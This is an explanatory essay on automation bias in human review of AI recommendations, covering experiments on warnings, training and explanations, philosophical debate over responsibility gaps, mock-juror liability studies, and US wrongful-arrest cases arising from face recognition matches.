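A warning can also be about the user's own behaviour. In an experiment described in Skitka's report to NASA, 144 students did the flight task again, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. The aid failed to flag six events and gave six wrong instructions. In training, some students learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map, while others learned that they had to. A third group also learned that people tend to rely too much on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them.

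The students who could verify followed an average of 3.84 (64%) of the six wrong instructions. Those who had to verify followed 3.31 (55%), which was not a significant improvement, and those who had learned about the errors followed 2.59 (43%). Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen made no difference.

Specific training worked better than an order to check, which gives some support to the EU AI Act's requirement that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. But even the trained students followed more than two in five wrong instructions. The training also had no effect on omission errors. Students missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid did not flag. When the aid doesn't flag an event, there is no instruction to check. Likewise, a recruiter who has learned about automation bias may question the names on her list more closely without wondering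 who is missing.

Working in pairs did not help the students either. But one student in each pair made all the responses while the other helped watch the screen and did multiplication problems, so the study is not a close test of the AI Act's rule that two people must separately confirm some biometric identifications.

Letting people experience an aid's failures may do more to make them check it carefully than describing those failures. Kupfer and colleagues cite several experiments on industrial process control in which an aid failed during training, and people then relied on it less and checked it more. A deployer that plants errors in a ranking to test its reviewers might therefore also train them. But Vicente and Matute note that a bad first impression can also make people reluctant to use a system when it is right.

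### Explanations and evidence

There is only weak evidence that users catch more errors when a system explains its output, though many developers hope they will. Romeo and Conti conclude from the 35 studies they reviewed that explanations may make a system more acceptable to users but often fail to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. Very technical explanations can increase misplaced trust, and so can very simple ones, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. Vicente and Matute cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

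The checking model suggests why. An explanation reduces errors only if it makes them easier to find, and many explanations give the user more to read but nothing to test. A commentary in Tech Policy Press, *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop*, similarly argues that explanations help when using them is easier than doing the task unaided and when people have a real incentive to examine the output. Romeo and Conti cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people are more likely to trust a system too much when its output is harder to verify.

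Suppose a recruiter's software ranks an applicant first and lists her six years managing a marketing team as the reason. If the explanation links to the relevant line in her application, the recruiter can confirm it in a few seconds. If the software instead shows that "leadership potential" contributed 23% of the score, the recruiter can't check that, though it may sound more impressive. Romeo and Conti recommend explanations that encourage people to verify the output independently, as the linked explanation does.

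A display can also direct users to where a check is most likely to find an error. In the car-buying experiment described earlier, people noticed more of the language model's errors when coloured highlighting marked doubtful information. This helps only if the highlighting marks the information that is likely to be wrong. If the system rates an error as reliable, the error gets no highlighting, and users may then check it even less.

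Explanations of a ranked list usually cover only the items the user sees, so they don't expose mistakes about the others. A good explanation of why ten applicants are at the top doesn't reveal that the software misread the qualifications of the applicant in 57th place. In the personnel-selection experiment, the dashboard underrated one applicant in each task because it did not recognise an academic title. People could find that error only because the applicant was still on the list.

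A more radical approach is to give people evidence without a recommendation. The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a version of this in 2023, called evaluative AI. The user suggests a hypothesis, such as that a particular applicant would be good at the job, and the system presents evidence for and against it. This gives the user less to defer to. But someone still has to decide which hypotheses to examine, and with 200 applicants the recruiter would probably need a ranking to do that.

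### Judging first

A system can also make people think before it shows them its answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three such designs in 2021. One asked people to decide for themselves first, one made them wait for the AI's recommendation, and one showed the recommendation only on request. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with displaying the recommendation and an explanation. However, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A deployer that used them might face complaints, or its staff might click through the first step without thinking.

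The point at which people see a ranking can also affect how they feel about their decision. Kupfer and colleagues describe an experiment by Langer and others in which people either saw an automatic ranking of applicants straight away or looked at the applicants' information first. Those who saw the ranking first were less satisfied with their decisions and less confident in their own ability. Reviewers might therefore be more willing to accept a delay in seeing the ranking, although greater satisfaction does not show that they chose better.

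Having people make a judgment before they see the system's output has a drawback when the system is more accurate than they are. Once they have committed to an answer, they may resist good advice as well as bad, as the clinicians described earlier seem to have done.

The recruiter can't judge all 200 applicants before she sees the ranking, but she could read ten applications at random, decide which are suitable, and only then look up where the software placed them. At three minutes each, this would take half an hour. It would give her a small independent test of the ranking and a sense of the whole field, which might help her notice if the top ten seemed oddly similar. She could still start to defer to the ranking as soon as she saw it.

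### How much suspicion is too much?

Most of these measures make people doubt the system more, so they can lead to under-reliance. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and a new warning raises the share of errors that users catch from 40% to 70%. They catch 15 more errors. But if the warning also makes them reject an extra 2% of the 950 good recommendations, they make 19 new mistakes. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, the decisions get slightly worse overall, and the warning would help only if the extra rejections stayed below about 1.6% (15 ÷ 950).

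The balance depends heavily on how often the system fails. In Vicente and Matute's task, one recommendation in six was wrong. At that rate, 1,000 recommendations include about 167 errors. The same improvement catches 50 more of them, and users could reject an extra 6% of good recommendations before the benefit disappeared. As with the emissions figures, the many planted errors make suspicion look more useful than it would be with a more reliable system.

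In their first experiment, the warned groups were no less accurate than the uninformed group when the AI was right, so the warning did no visible harm. But most of those samples were very easy, so a warned person could ignore the AI altogether and still get them right. A recruiter or a doctor with a difficult case often can't do that.

Checking also takes time. Applying the five-minute check from the earlier example to each of ten applicants would add 50 minutes per vacancy. A deployer could limit checks to the cases where an error is most likely or would do the most harm, but it would need a way to recognise them. Without one, checking a random sample may be a better use of the reviewer's time.

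### Changing the list itself

The remaining measures change what the user sees. For example, a deployer could shuffle the top ten results. People might still favour the top of the list, as the digital library users did with shuffled lists and the fingerprint examiners may have done. But shuffling would assign that advantage at random, so no group of applicants would consistently benefit from it across many vacancies.

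The examiners did not know that the order was random. A recruiter who knew would have no reason to think better of the first applicant, though she might still read that application first and most carefully. Shuffling also discards the ranking, so if she reads only five of ten applications, she may miss the best-ranked applicant half the time. Shuffling therefore suits short lists that the user reads in full. A milder version would shuffle only applicants with nearly equal scores, where the order carries little information about quality but a small bias in the scores can decide who comes first.

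Hiding the scores would probably change less, since differences between scores had little clear effect on final decisions in the fingerprint and robbery experiments. It would also prevent users from telling a near tie from a wide gap. But it might help when none of the candidates is right, if high scores across the list make people more willing to choose someone.

A more direct remedy for that problem is a minimum score, below which the system reports no good match and returns no candidates, so the user has nobody to misidentify. Letting the user reject every candidate is not enough, because most participants in the robbery experiment had that option and still identified an innocent man.

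The minimum has to be high enough to exclude lookalikes and low enough to keep a true match in a poor photograph, and no setting does both perfectly. Users may also take "no good match" as proof that the person is not in the database. The students in the flight task missed many events because the aid did not alert them, so a message like this could replace commission errors with omission errors. It would be safer to report what the system searched and how often it misses people who are in the database, and to let users see the weaker candidates on request.

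None of these changes helps the applicants below the cut-off. The best remedy for them is the random sample described earlier. The recruiter gains almost nothing from reading it, so the deployer would have to make it part of somebody's job and judge that person on whether they read the sample properly, not on how many suitable applicants they find. If the ranking is good, the sample may contain no suitable applicants, and a reviewer who has to find errors to justify the time has a reason to see errors that aren't there.

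## Who is morally responsible when the user follows a wrong ranking?

Suppose one of the 20 suitable applicants is ranked 150th out of 200 because the software doesn't recognise his foreign degree. The recruiter reads the top ten applications and rejects the rest without opening them. The applicant loses a fair chance of an interview, and the recruiter, her employer and the software company all contributed to that.

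Philosophers usually hold that people are to blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what happened and knew enough about it. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, calls these the control condition and the epistemic condition. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, writes that to be responsible, people must know the particular facts surrounding their action and be able to choose freely among suitable alternatives. Philosophers disagree about the details, but most accept that ignorance is no excuse for someone who should have known better. For example, a driver who reverses without looking and hits a child is to blame, even though the driver didn't know the child was there.

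### The applicant ranked 150th

If the software shows the recruiter only ten names, she has no control over this man's rejection. If she can open the other 190 applications, she has some control, but she doesn't know about him. She could guess that the software has missed somebody, so her blame depends on what she should have done in response. Few employers would expect her to read every application. With a free afternoon, she could reasonably read the random sample of 30 described earlier, but the chance of it including him is only 30/190, or about 16%. She may be negligent if she skips the sample, but he would probably have been rejected even if she had read it.

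The deployer has more control, because it chose the software, the cut-off and the recruiter's workload. It can also find out more. Suppose one applicant per vacancy falls below the cut-off because of a foreign degree, and the deployer samples 30 rejected applications for each of 20 vacancies. The chance that it comes across at least one of these people is

1 − (160/190)²⁰ ≈ 97%,

and on average it would find about three. That might be enough to make someone ask how the software treats foreign degrees.

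The provider could have found the fault before selling the software by scoring the same application with a domestic degree and then a foreign one. Because the test is so simple, the provider has a poor excuse for not knowing about the fault. It would have a better one if the error had come from something odd about this application, such as an unusual page layout. But the provider had no control over the cut-off or how much time the recruiter had.

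On these facts, the deployer and the provider meet the two conditions better than the recruiter does, although she is the one who rejected him.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

Matthias thinks sometimes nobody meets the conditions for moral responsibility. He starts with ordinary machines, whose manuals specify what they will do and so give the operator control over them. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles aren't supposed to do that.

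A machine that learns while in use upsets this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, the lifts in an office tower adapt to its traffic and leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The lifts learn by trial and error, so some mistakes are unavoidable, and the manufacturer could not have predicted this one. Matthias concludes that no one has enough control over such machines to be fairly held responsible for everything they do. Society must either give them up, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

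He also rejects the remedy of having an expert check the output and take responsibility for it. His example is a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. He writes that if every machine could have an expert to check it, nobody would need the machine. Likewise, a recruiter who has time to read all 200 applications doesn't need a ranked list.

The argument is weakest where it infers that someone who couldn't predict a particular error isn't responsible for it. Matthias considers a manufacturer that knows 97% of its lifts perform almost optimally, but dismisses this knowledge because a statistic is no guarantee against errors. But blame doesn't require a guarantee. An employer who knows that its software often puts suitable people below the cut-off, and uses it without any safeguard, has knowingly taken a risk with their applications. Santoni de Sio and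 Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, similarly conclude that if a manager puts a car on public roads knowing that its behaviour is not predictable enough, that knowledge is enough to make her culpable.

Matthias is right that the designer of a neural network can't tell what it has learned just by inspecting it. But the designer can test it, and a test is enough in the foreign-degree case. Matthias's argument is stronger for ranking software that keeps learning from an employer's choices, because the software may pass a test and later fail the same one.

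### Many hands and four kinds of gap

It can be hard to tell who is responsible even when the software doesn't learn from data. *Accountability in a computerized society* (Nissenbaum, 1996) describes four barriers to accountability. One is the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to say who is to blame. In the hiring case, one team chose the training data, another designed the score, a manager set the cut-off and the recruiter sent the rejections. The other barriers are that developers treat bugs as inevitable, that people blame the computer, and that companies own software without accepting liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) applies all four to machine learning.

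One of Nissenbaum's examples is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The number of programmers and executives involved obscured the responsibility of key individuals. This suggests that someone was responsible and that outsiders had trouble finding out who. When many people are involved, it is also possible that nobody is to blame, because each person made only a small and excusable mistake. If an organisation keeps poor records, outsiders can easily mistake one situation for the other.

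Santoni de Sio and Mecacci divide the responsibility gap into four.

| Gap | What is missing | In the hiring case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who can fairly be blamed | Everyone who contributed has a good excuse |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons to others | The recruiter can't tell the applicant why he came 150th |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a decision to the public | The employer is a public body, and only its supplier knows how the score works |
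| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and motivated to fulfil it | Nobody regards the unread applications as their job |

A remedy for one gap can leave the others open. If the software explained its scores, the recruiter could answer the applicant's question, but that wouldn't make anyone look for the next person like him. A compensation scheme that pays victims without proof of fault wouldn't either. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call the belief that such measures are enough "solutionism". The gap in active responsibility seems the most serious for people below the cut-off, because they rarely know they have anything to complain about.

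### Does a gap do any harm?

Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that there is no responsibility gap. He treats responsibility as a flexible practice that includes asking for reasons and correcting behaviour as well as blaming. Even if nobody deserves blame for the misread degree, the applicant can ask the employer for an explanation, and the employer can have the software fixed. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks responsibility is only about blame, but it assumes that someone can give the explanation, and the recruiter can't.

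Peter Königs accepted in 2022 that responsibility gaps might occur, but thought we needn't worry much about them. He challenged those who do worry to show when gaps occur and why they are bad. Simpson and Müller had earlier made a related point, that when a bridge collapses even though its builders took every reasonable precaution, people accept that nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller would treat AI the same way, provided the risk is as low as technology allows and no individual bears more of it than necessary. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that nobody has yet settled what reasonable care means for AI, and that engineers shouldn't settle it alone.

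Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, argues against Königs that a responsibility gap is a problem by definition, so nobody can coherently acknowledge one and be indifferent to it. This argument is inadequate because calling something a gap doesn't show that anyone is worse off.

A better reply is that, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue, people who design and run these systems have less reason to be careful if they can regularly escape blame. An optimist could answer that fines and compulsory compensation would keep them careful without anyone being to blame. That might work for a wrongful arrest, but it would work badly for the applicant ranked 150th, because a legal claim needs evidence of harm and he doesn't know he was harmed. Blame has the same limitation, since people can't blame anyone for an error they never discover. His case is therefore a stronger reason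 to give someone the job of looking for errors than to worry about gaps in blame.

The deployer could take on that job voluntarily. Nyholm and Lang propose something like this for medical AI whose workings doctors can't inspect. The people involved would accept some moral responsibility for errors even when they were not strictly to blame. An employer might promise to answer for the software's mistakes as it would for its staff's, and to reread any rejected application on request. Such a promise would be useful only if the employer had the staff and records to keep it.

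### When the operator takes the blame

The opposite danger is that someone with little control gets most of the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system, at the expense of the human operator nearest to it.

In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators thought there was too much water in the system, so they shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. They were wrong, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level they needed to know, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the pipe that set off the accident. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

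In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly manually. They raised the nose when they should have lowered it, and all 228 people on board died. News reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion. Elish points out that Airbus knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the parts. Elish adds that research had long shown that people lose manual skills when they rely on automation and are bad at taking over suddenly in an emergency. American rules nevertheless make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft.

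Elish draws on a few famous accidents and their coverage in the American press, so her evidence shows that crumple zones occur but not how often. In her counterexample, the Therac-25 overdoses, reports blamed the machine rather than the technicians, who had no way of knowing that it had malfunctioned. The overdoses became public almost two years after the first one, when inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. Elish expects crumple zones mostly immediately after a highly publicised accident.

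If she is right, a police examiner who identifies the wrong person from a candidate list is at risk of being blamed, because a wrongful arrest has a victim, a date and a named person who made the mistake. The applicant ranked 150th just gets a standard rejection. People who use rankings may therefore be blamed too much for their commission errors, while nobody is blamed for omissions.

### "The user had the final say"

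Employers and software companies can argue that the user is responsible because the user made the final decision. This is plausible for some commission errors. If the recruiter invites an unsuitable applicant whose application she had plenty of time to read, she can't fairly blame the software for ranking him second.

The argument assumes that whoever decides last controls the outcome. This is true only if the user has enough time, relevant information and real power to depart from the list. A fingerprint examiner with a week to compare two clear prints, and permission to reject every candidate, has all three. A border officer with a few seconds lacks the time. A recruiter who receives only ten names has neither the information nor the power to select the applicant ranked 150th.

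Real power also requires the freedom to use the controls a system provides. If the recruiter's manager measures her by speed and questions every departure from the ranking, she may know that she ought to look further and still feel unable to do so. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe soldiers who similarly know the law but can't resist pressure from their superiors to use a new weapon in a certain way. Such pressure doesn't fully excuse the people under it, but it gives their superiors a share of the blame.

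The user needs to know roughly how often the system is wrong, because that determines how much checking is reasonable. If the system is very reliable, she may reasonably check only a few recommendations, and she will then sometimes follow a wrong one without being at fault. Having the final say does not make her blameworthy in such a case, but she still owes the affected person an explanation and an effort to put things right.

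Even when the user is to blame, the others may be too. Kiener argues that AI creates an abundance of responsible people, where other writers see a gap in responsibility. Blaming one person doesn't reduce the blame another deserves. If an employer gives every recruiter half an hour for 200 applications and a recruiter carelessly skims them, she is fully to blame for her carelessness and the employer is fully to blame for the time limit.

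### Does a predictable bias excuse the user?

In the flight-task experiment, students followed most of the aid's wrong instructions, although they could have checked every one. If most people would have made the same mistake, blaming one person for it seems harsh.

But people can be to blame for common mistakes, such as speeding. It matters more whether the person could have resisted the bias with reasonable effort. The evidence on this is mixed. Some students resisted the wrong instructions much better than others, and training about the bias helped, but even the trained students followed many of the wrong instructions. People evidently have some control over the bias, but not enough to escape it by deciding to be careful. That seems to reduce the user's blame without removing it. A user who knows about the bias and has an easy way to counter it, such as judging a few applications before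 she opens the ranking, has less of an excuse than one who doesn't.

Automation bias is much easier to predict for a group than for one person. Suppose 100 recruiters each receive a wrong recommendation, and their employer knows that people in their position follow about half of such recommendations. The employer can expect about 50 mistakes, although nobody can say which recruiters will make them. Each recruiter may believe that she will be one of the careful ones. The employer doesn't have that excuse, and it can change the workload, the training or the software.

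Because the bias is predictable, the deployer and the provider each have a duty to reduce it as far as they control its causes. They fail in that duty if they rely on a reviewer to catch errors in conditions where they know most reviewers won't. Calling the result "the user's automation bias" may be accurate psychology, but it can also make the user a crumple zone by presenting a fault in how the organisation arranged the work as the user's own.

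### Meaningful human control

In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a theory of how to arrange the work so that someone can fairly be held responsible. They call it meaningful human control, a phrase from debates about autonomous weapons. It applies to the whole combination of people, machines and organisation and has two conditions, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci set out in their paper on the four gaps.

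The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts. The hiring software fails this condition when it marks an applicant down because it doesn't recognise the name of his degree, which has nothing to do with whether he is suitable. The recruiter could make up for this only if she sees his application.

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing, developing or using the system to understand what it can and can't do. That person must also recognise that others may legitimately hold them responsible for it, and be capable of fulfilling that role. The recruiter doesn't meet this condition if nobody has told her about the software's limits. A head of recruitment might, if she received the error figures, could change the cut-off and knew she would have to answer for the results. She wouldn't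 need to see any individual application. Meeting this condition seems more achievable than getting every user to catch every error.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci apply the theory to a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The legal process treated the safety driver as the person in control because she could have braked. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also count Uber, which chose to test unready features on public roads, and the Arizona authorities, who allowed the tests because they wanted to attract technology companies. The car's behaviour also depended on the plans of Uber and the authorities, so both appear to share the blame and owe the victim's family an explanation.

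The theory leaves open whose reasons are relevant, so someone has to decide. An employer may want a quick shortlist while applicants want a fair reading, and software that tracks the employer's reasons could ignore the applicants'. The theory is also more useful for designing a system than for judging an accident, because it can be used to identify people who should have been in a position to take responsibility, but not to determine how much blame each deserves.

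### How people assign blame

Experiments with mock jurors, who read about an invented lawsuit and give a verdict, show how people assign blame when a doctor uses AI. These experiments are about legal liability and none uses a ranked list, so they are only a rough guide to how people would judge a recruiter.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2020) tested a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults. Each read one of four scenarios in which an AI recommended either standard or non-standard treatment, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. When the AI recommended standard care, doctors who accepted the advice faced less liability than those who rejected it. When it recommended non-standard care, rejecting the advice did not similarly reduce liability.

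Part of the first result may have little to do with AI. A doctor who rejects AI advice to give standard care also gives the patient an unusual treatment, which jurors might hold against her even without the AI. The second result is more striking, because a doctor who gives standard care would normally expect that to protect her. Stremitzer told Relias Media that doctors who strongly believe the AI is wrong should still reject its advice, because doing so could prevent harm. That recommendation is good for patients, but doctors who follow it accept a legal risk.

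In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer. The table shows the percentage who found the radiologist liable. The exact figures come from AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology, and the approximate one comes from Medicine@Brown (2025).

| What the AI did | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
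| Missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| Found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| Missed it too, and jurors learned how often its "all clear" results are wrong | About 33% | – |
| Found it, and jurors learned that half of its alerts are false | 48.8% | – |

Bernstein concluded that a radiologist could be worse off missing something the AI found than missing it without AI, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). The jurors' reaction is partly reasonable, because a bleed the AI found was probably visible and one it also missed may have been hard to see, but the radiologist made the same mistake in every version.

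These verdicts would give users a reason to defer. Suppose, purely for illustration, that people judged recruiters as these jurors judged the radiologist in the brain-bleed case. A recruiter thinks that an applicant near the bottom of the ranking has a 60% chance of doing the job well, and that the one in second place has a 55% chance. If she overrules the software and the hire fails, the chance that she gets the blame is 73%. If she follows it and the hire fails, the chance is 50%. Her overall risk of blame is

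0.40 × 0.73 ≈ 29% if she chooses the lower-ranked applicant, and

0.45 × 0.50 ≈ 23% if she chooses the higher-ranked one.

She protects herself by choosing the applicant she thinks is worse. The lower-ranked applicant would need about a 69% chance of success for the two risks to be equal.

Telling people the error rates would reduce the blame but not necessarily the incentive to defer. Using the table's two figures for jurors who knew the error rates, the risk of blame is 0.40 × 0.49 ≈ 20% for overriding the ranking and 0.45 × 0.33 ≈ 15% for deferring to it. Both kinds of blame fall by about a third, so deferring is still safer, and the lower-ranked applicant would still need about a 70% chance for overriding to be as safe. Different error rates might well give a different result.

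Changing how people work may help more. In a follow-up study by researchers from Brown, Penn State and Seton Hall, published in March 2026, mock jurors again considered a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that there were nearly 300 jurors, in two groups. When the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after the AI's alert, nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care. That fell to 53% when the radiologist had first read the scan independently and then again with the AI's result. If the groups were about equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly 11 to 33 percentage points.

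AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that the study did not test cases in which the AI misses something. Still, the study suggests that a recruiter who judged some applications before opening the ranking might get less blame for departing from it later, which would reduce the pressure to defer. Reducing blame in this way could also reward a show of diligence, because the radiologist who read the scan twice was just as wrong as the one who read it once.

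## Whom does the law hold responsible?

Whom the law holds responsible depends on what went wrong and who sues. A man jailed after a false face match can sue the detective for violating his constitutional rights. A rejected applicant can claim that hiring software discriminates, and an injured patient can claim that medical software is defective. These claims have such different legal tests that a user's failure to check the software can decide one case and hardly matter in another.

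### The detective who relied on a face search

In the United States, an arrest is a seizure under the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* explains that a seizure must be reasonable, which ordinarily means that police need a warrant supported by probable cause. Probable cause is, roughly, enough reliable evidence for a reasonable person to believe that the suspect committed the crime. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky ruled in a case about a detective who had allegedly relied on face recognition alone.

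*Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, an article on the Argentine legal news site Diario Judicial, gives the fullest account of the case, *Osorio v. Kilmer*. In August 2024, a man tried to cash a suspicious cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. The teller thought his driving licence was fake and refused. Ryan Kilmer, a detective, ran a still from the security video through face recognition software, which linked it to a police mugshot and to a Facebook profile under another name. Kilmer concluded that the suspect was Alain Vizcay Osorio, the man in the mugshot. In the images in the court file, Osorio and the man at the bank are both black and have facial hair, but their head shapes, features, haircuts and complexions differ.

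Kilmer then signed a criminal complaint stating that he had found the mugshot with investigative tools and that it matched the video. Police in Florida arrested Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, in January 2025. He spent about two weeks in custody. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May, after he showed that he had been at work in Nebraska when the man presented the cheque.

Osorio sued Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution. Kilmer claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated a right that was clearly established at the time. He argued that no earlier case had held that relying only on face recognition was unconstitutional. Judge S. Chad Meredith refused him immunity at this stage. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, quotes the judge's view that police can't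 arrest someone on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

Meredith thought earlier decisions had already established that police may not base probable cause on unreliable evidence or obtain arrests with recklessly false statements. He added that the violation was obvious even without those decisions. As an example, he imagined a detective who walks down a street, asks a Magic 8 Ball (a toy that gives random answers) about each passer-by, and requests a warrant for the first person it picks out.

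The comparison understates the software's reliability a little, because a face search, unlike the toy, provides some evidence. Meredith partly conceded this when he wrote that face recognition is probably more reliable than the toy. The stronger points against Kilmer are that the two men looked different and that he allegedly hid how he had found Osorio.

The second point matters because the judge who issues a warrant is another reviewer. A judge who reads about "investigative tools" can't know that police found the suspect through a database search, so has no reason to ask how many other people resembled the man in the video. According to ID Tech, Meredith saw "good reason" to believe that the court would have refused the warrant if it had been given a full account. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Ohio has supported a similar complaint in *State v. Tolbert*, which involves a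 murder investigation. It argues that Cleveland police improperly hid their reliance on face recognition when they applied for a search warrant.

Kilmer also cited a case in which an officer arrested someone without verifying information and the court found nothing unlawful. Meredith replied that nobody had accused that officer of misleading a judge, and that the officer's information came from an FBI file. He held that failing to check the FBI's work is materially different from doing nothing to corroborate an AI's. The distinction is reasonable if the file records something a person has already investigated, but it would be less convincing if the file contained only an unchecked database match.

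None of this establishes that Kilmer is liable. Meredith had to assume that Osorio's allegations were true, and Kilmer, who denies wrongdoing, could still get immunity if the evidence shows that he did more than Osorio alleges. But his department's policy may hurt him. Under that policy, face recognition results are leads that can't establish probable cause without further investigation, so Meredith considered Kilmer to have been on notice. A written warning from the deployer can therefore make the user easier to blame, even if the deployer does nothing to make sure people follow it.

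### Why a lineup may not confirm a match

After a face search, police often show a witness the suspect's photograph in a lineup. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* describes a case from Jacksonville, Florida. Investigators searched for the face of a man who had sold a stolen car, and the software returned Jalil Richardson as an 85% match. Richardson lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and his time cards showed that he was at work during the sale. He still spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and another 53 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges.

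The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office said it would be wrong to assume that face recognition was the deciding factor. But the only other investigative technique Reason identified was a photo lineup, which investigators showed to the witness and his brother.

A lineup places the suspect's photograph among "fillers", photographs of people the police know to be innocent. It tests the witness's memory fairly only if an innocent suspect is no more likely than a filler to resemble the culprit. A face search breaks that condition because it selects people for their resemblance to the culprit. The fillers can make this worse because police choose them to resemble the suspect, not the culprit, as the ACLU explains in a passage Reason quotes from another Florida lawsuit. The fillers then resemble the culprit only indirectly, through the suspect, so an innocent suspect may well be the closest match to what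 the witness remembers.

Invented figures can illustrate how much this weakens an identification. Suppose a witness picks a guilty suspect 60% of the time, and picks an innocent one 10% of the time when the police suspected him for a reason unrelated to his appearance, such as a car parked nearby. An identification is then 0.60 ÷ 0.10 = 6 times as likely if the suspect is guilty as if he is innocent, so it raises an even chance of guilt to 6/7, or 86%.

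If a search led the police to an innocent man because he looks like the culprit, the witness might pick him 50% of the time. An identification is then only 1.2 times (0.60 ÷ 0.50) as likely if the suspect is guilty as if he is innocent, so it raises an even chance of guilt to 55% (1.2/2.2). Even if a second witness judged independently and agreed, the chance would rise only to 59% (1.44/2.44), compared with 97% (36/37) for the suspect with the parked car.

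The witness in this example is honest and has a good memory. The problem is that the search and the lineup both rely on the same fact, that the suspect looks like the culprit.

### Detroit's rule of independent evidence

Detroit has a rule against treating a lineup as confirmation of a face recognition match. Jones (2026), in *The Face of Criminality*, recounts how Detroit police took Robert Williams from his home in front of his family in January 2020, after face recognition software misidentified him from a boutique's security footage. According to Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, the 2024 settlement of his case bars detectives from holding a lineup based on a face search alone, or seeking an arrest warrant based only on a face search and the lineup that followed it. They must document independent and reliable evidence, and a supervisor must review it.

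An opinion piece in Eurasia Review turns this into a simple test. Without the software's suggestion, what reliable evidence would connect the suspect to the crime? On the facts reported, there would be none in Richardson's case, and the time cards would be evidence against Richardson's involvement.

The test also catches errors that better software can't prevent. Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* describes a third case involving Jacksonville police, in which a sex offender sent an undercover officer photographs copied from another man's Facebook page. The sheriff's office searched for the face, found the man in the photographs and arrested him. The software seems to have identified him correctly, but he had nothing to do with the crime. A perfectly accurate examiner comparing the same pictures would have made the same mistake.

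Requiring independent evidence means that detectives will sometimes have the right person but be unable to arrest them yet. That seems acceptable when the alternative is to jail people because they resemble someone else. The settlement governs only one city's police, but ID Tech reports that a committee in New Jersey has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants there.

### The departments behind the detective

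Under the Supreme Court's 1978 *Monell* decision, a person whose constitutional rights were violated by an American city's officer can win damages from the city only by showing that its own policy or custom caused the violation. Inadequate training can count, but only if the city was deliberately indifferent to the danger. This makes the detective easier to sue than the deployer, even where the deployer arranged the work badly.

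Angela Lipps is trying to meet that standard in Fargo, North Dakota. According to Wendela, in *Tennessee Grandmother's $10M Lawsuit Exposes the Risks of AI Policing*, federal marshals arrested Lipps in Tennessee in July 2025 over a series of bank thefts in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. She spent nearly six months in jail. Bank records then showed she had been in Tennessee during the thefts, and prosecutors dropped the case. She is seeking $10 million from the city and from Lucas Heck, the detective who requested the warrant.

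Police in neighbouring West Fargo, not Heck, ran the search and passed on the result. In its answer to the lawsuit, described in Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*, Fargo admits that its police had no formal written policy on face recognition and gave no in-house training in it. But the city and Heck deny violating Lipps's rights. They say that investigators also used other methods, and that any fault belongs to Lipps or to parties the city doesn't control. According to Biometric Update, the city has a real chance of winning.

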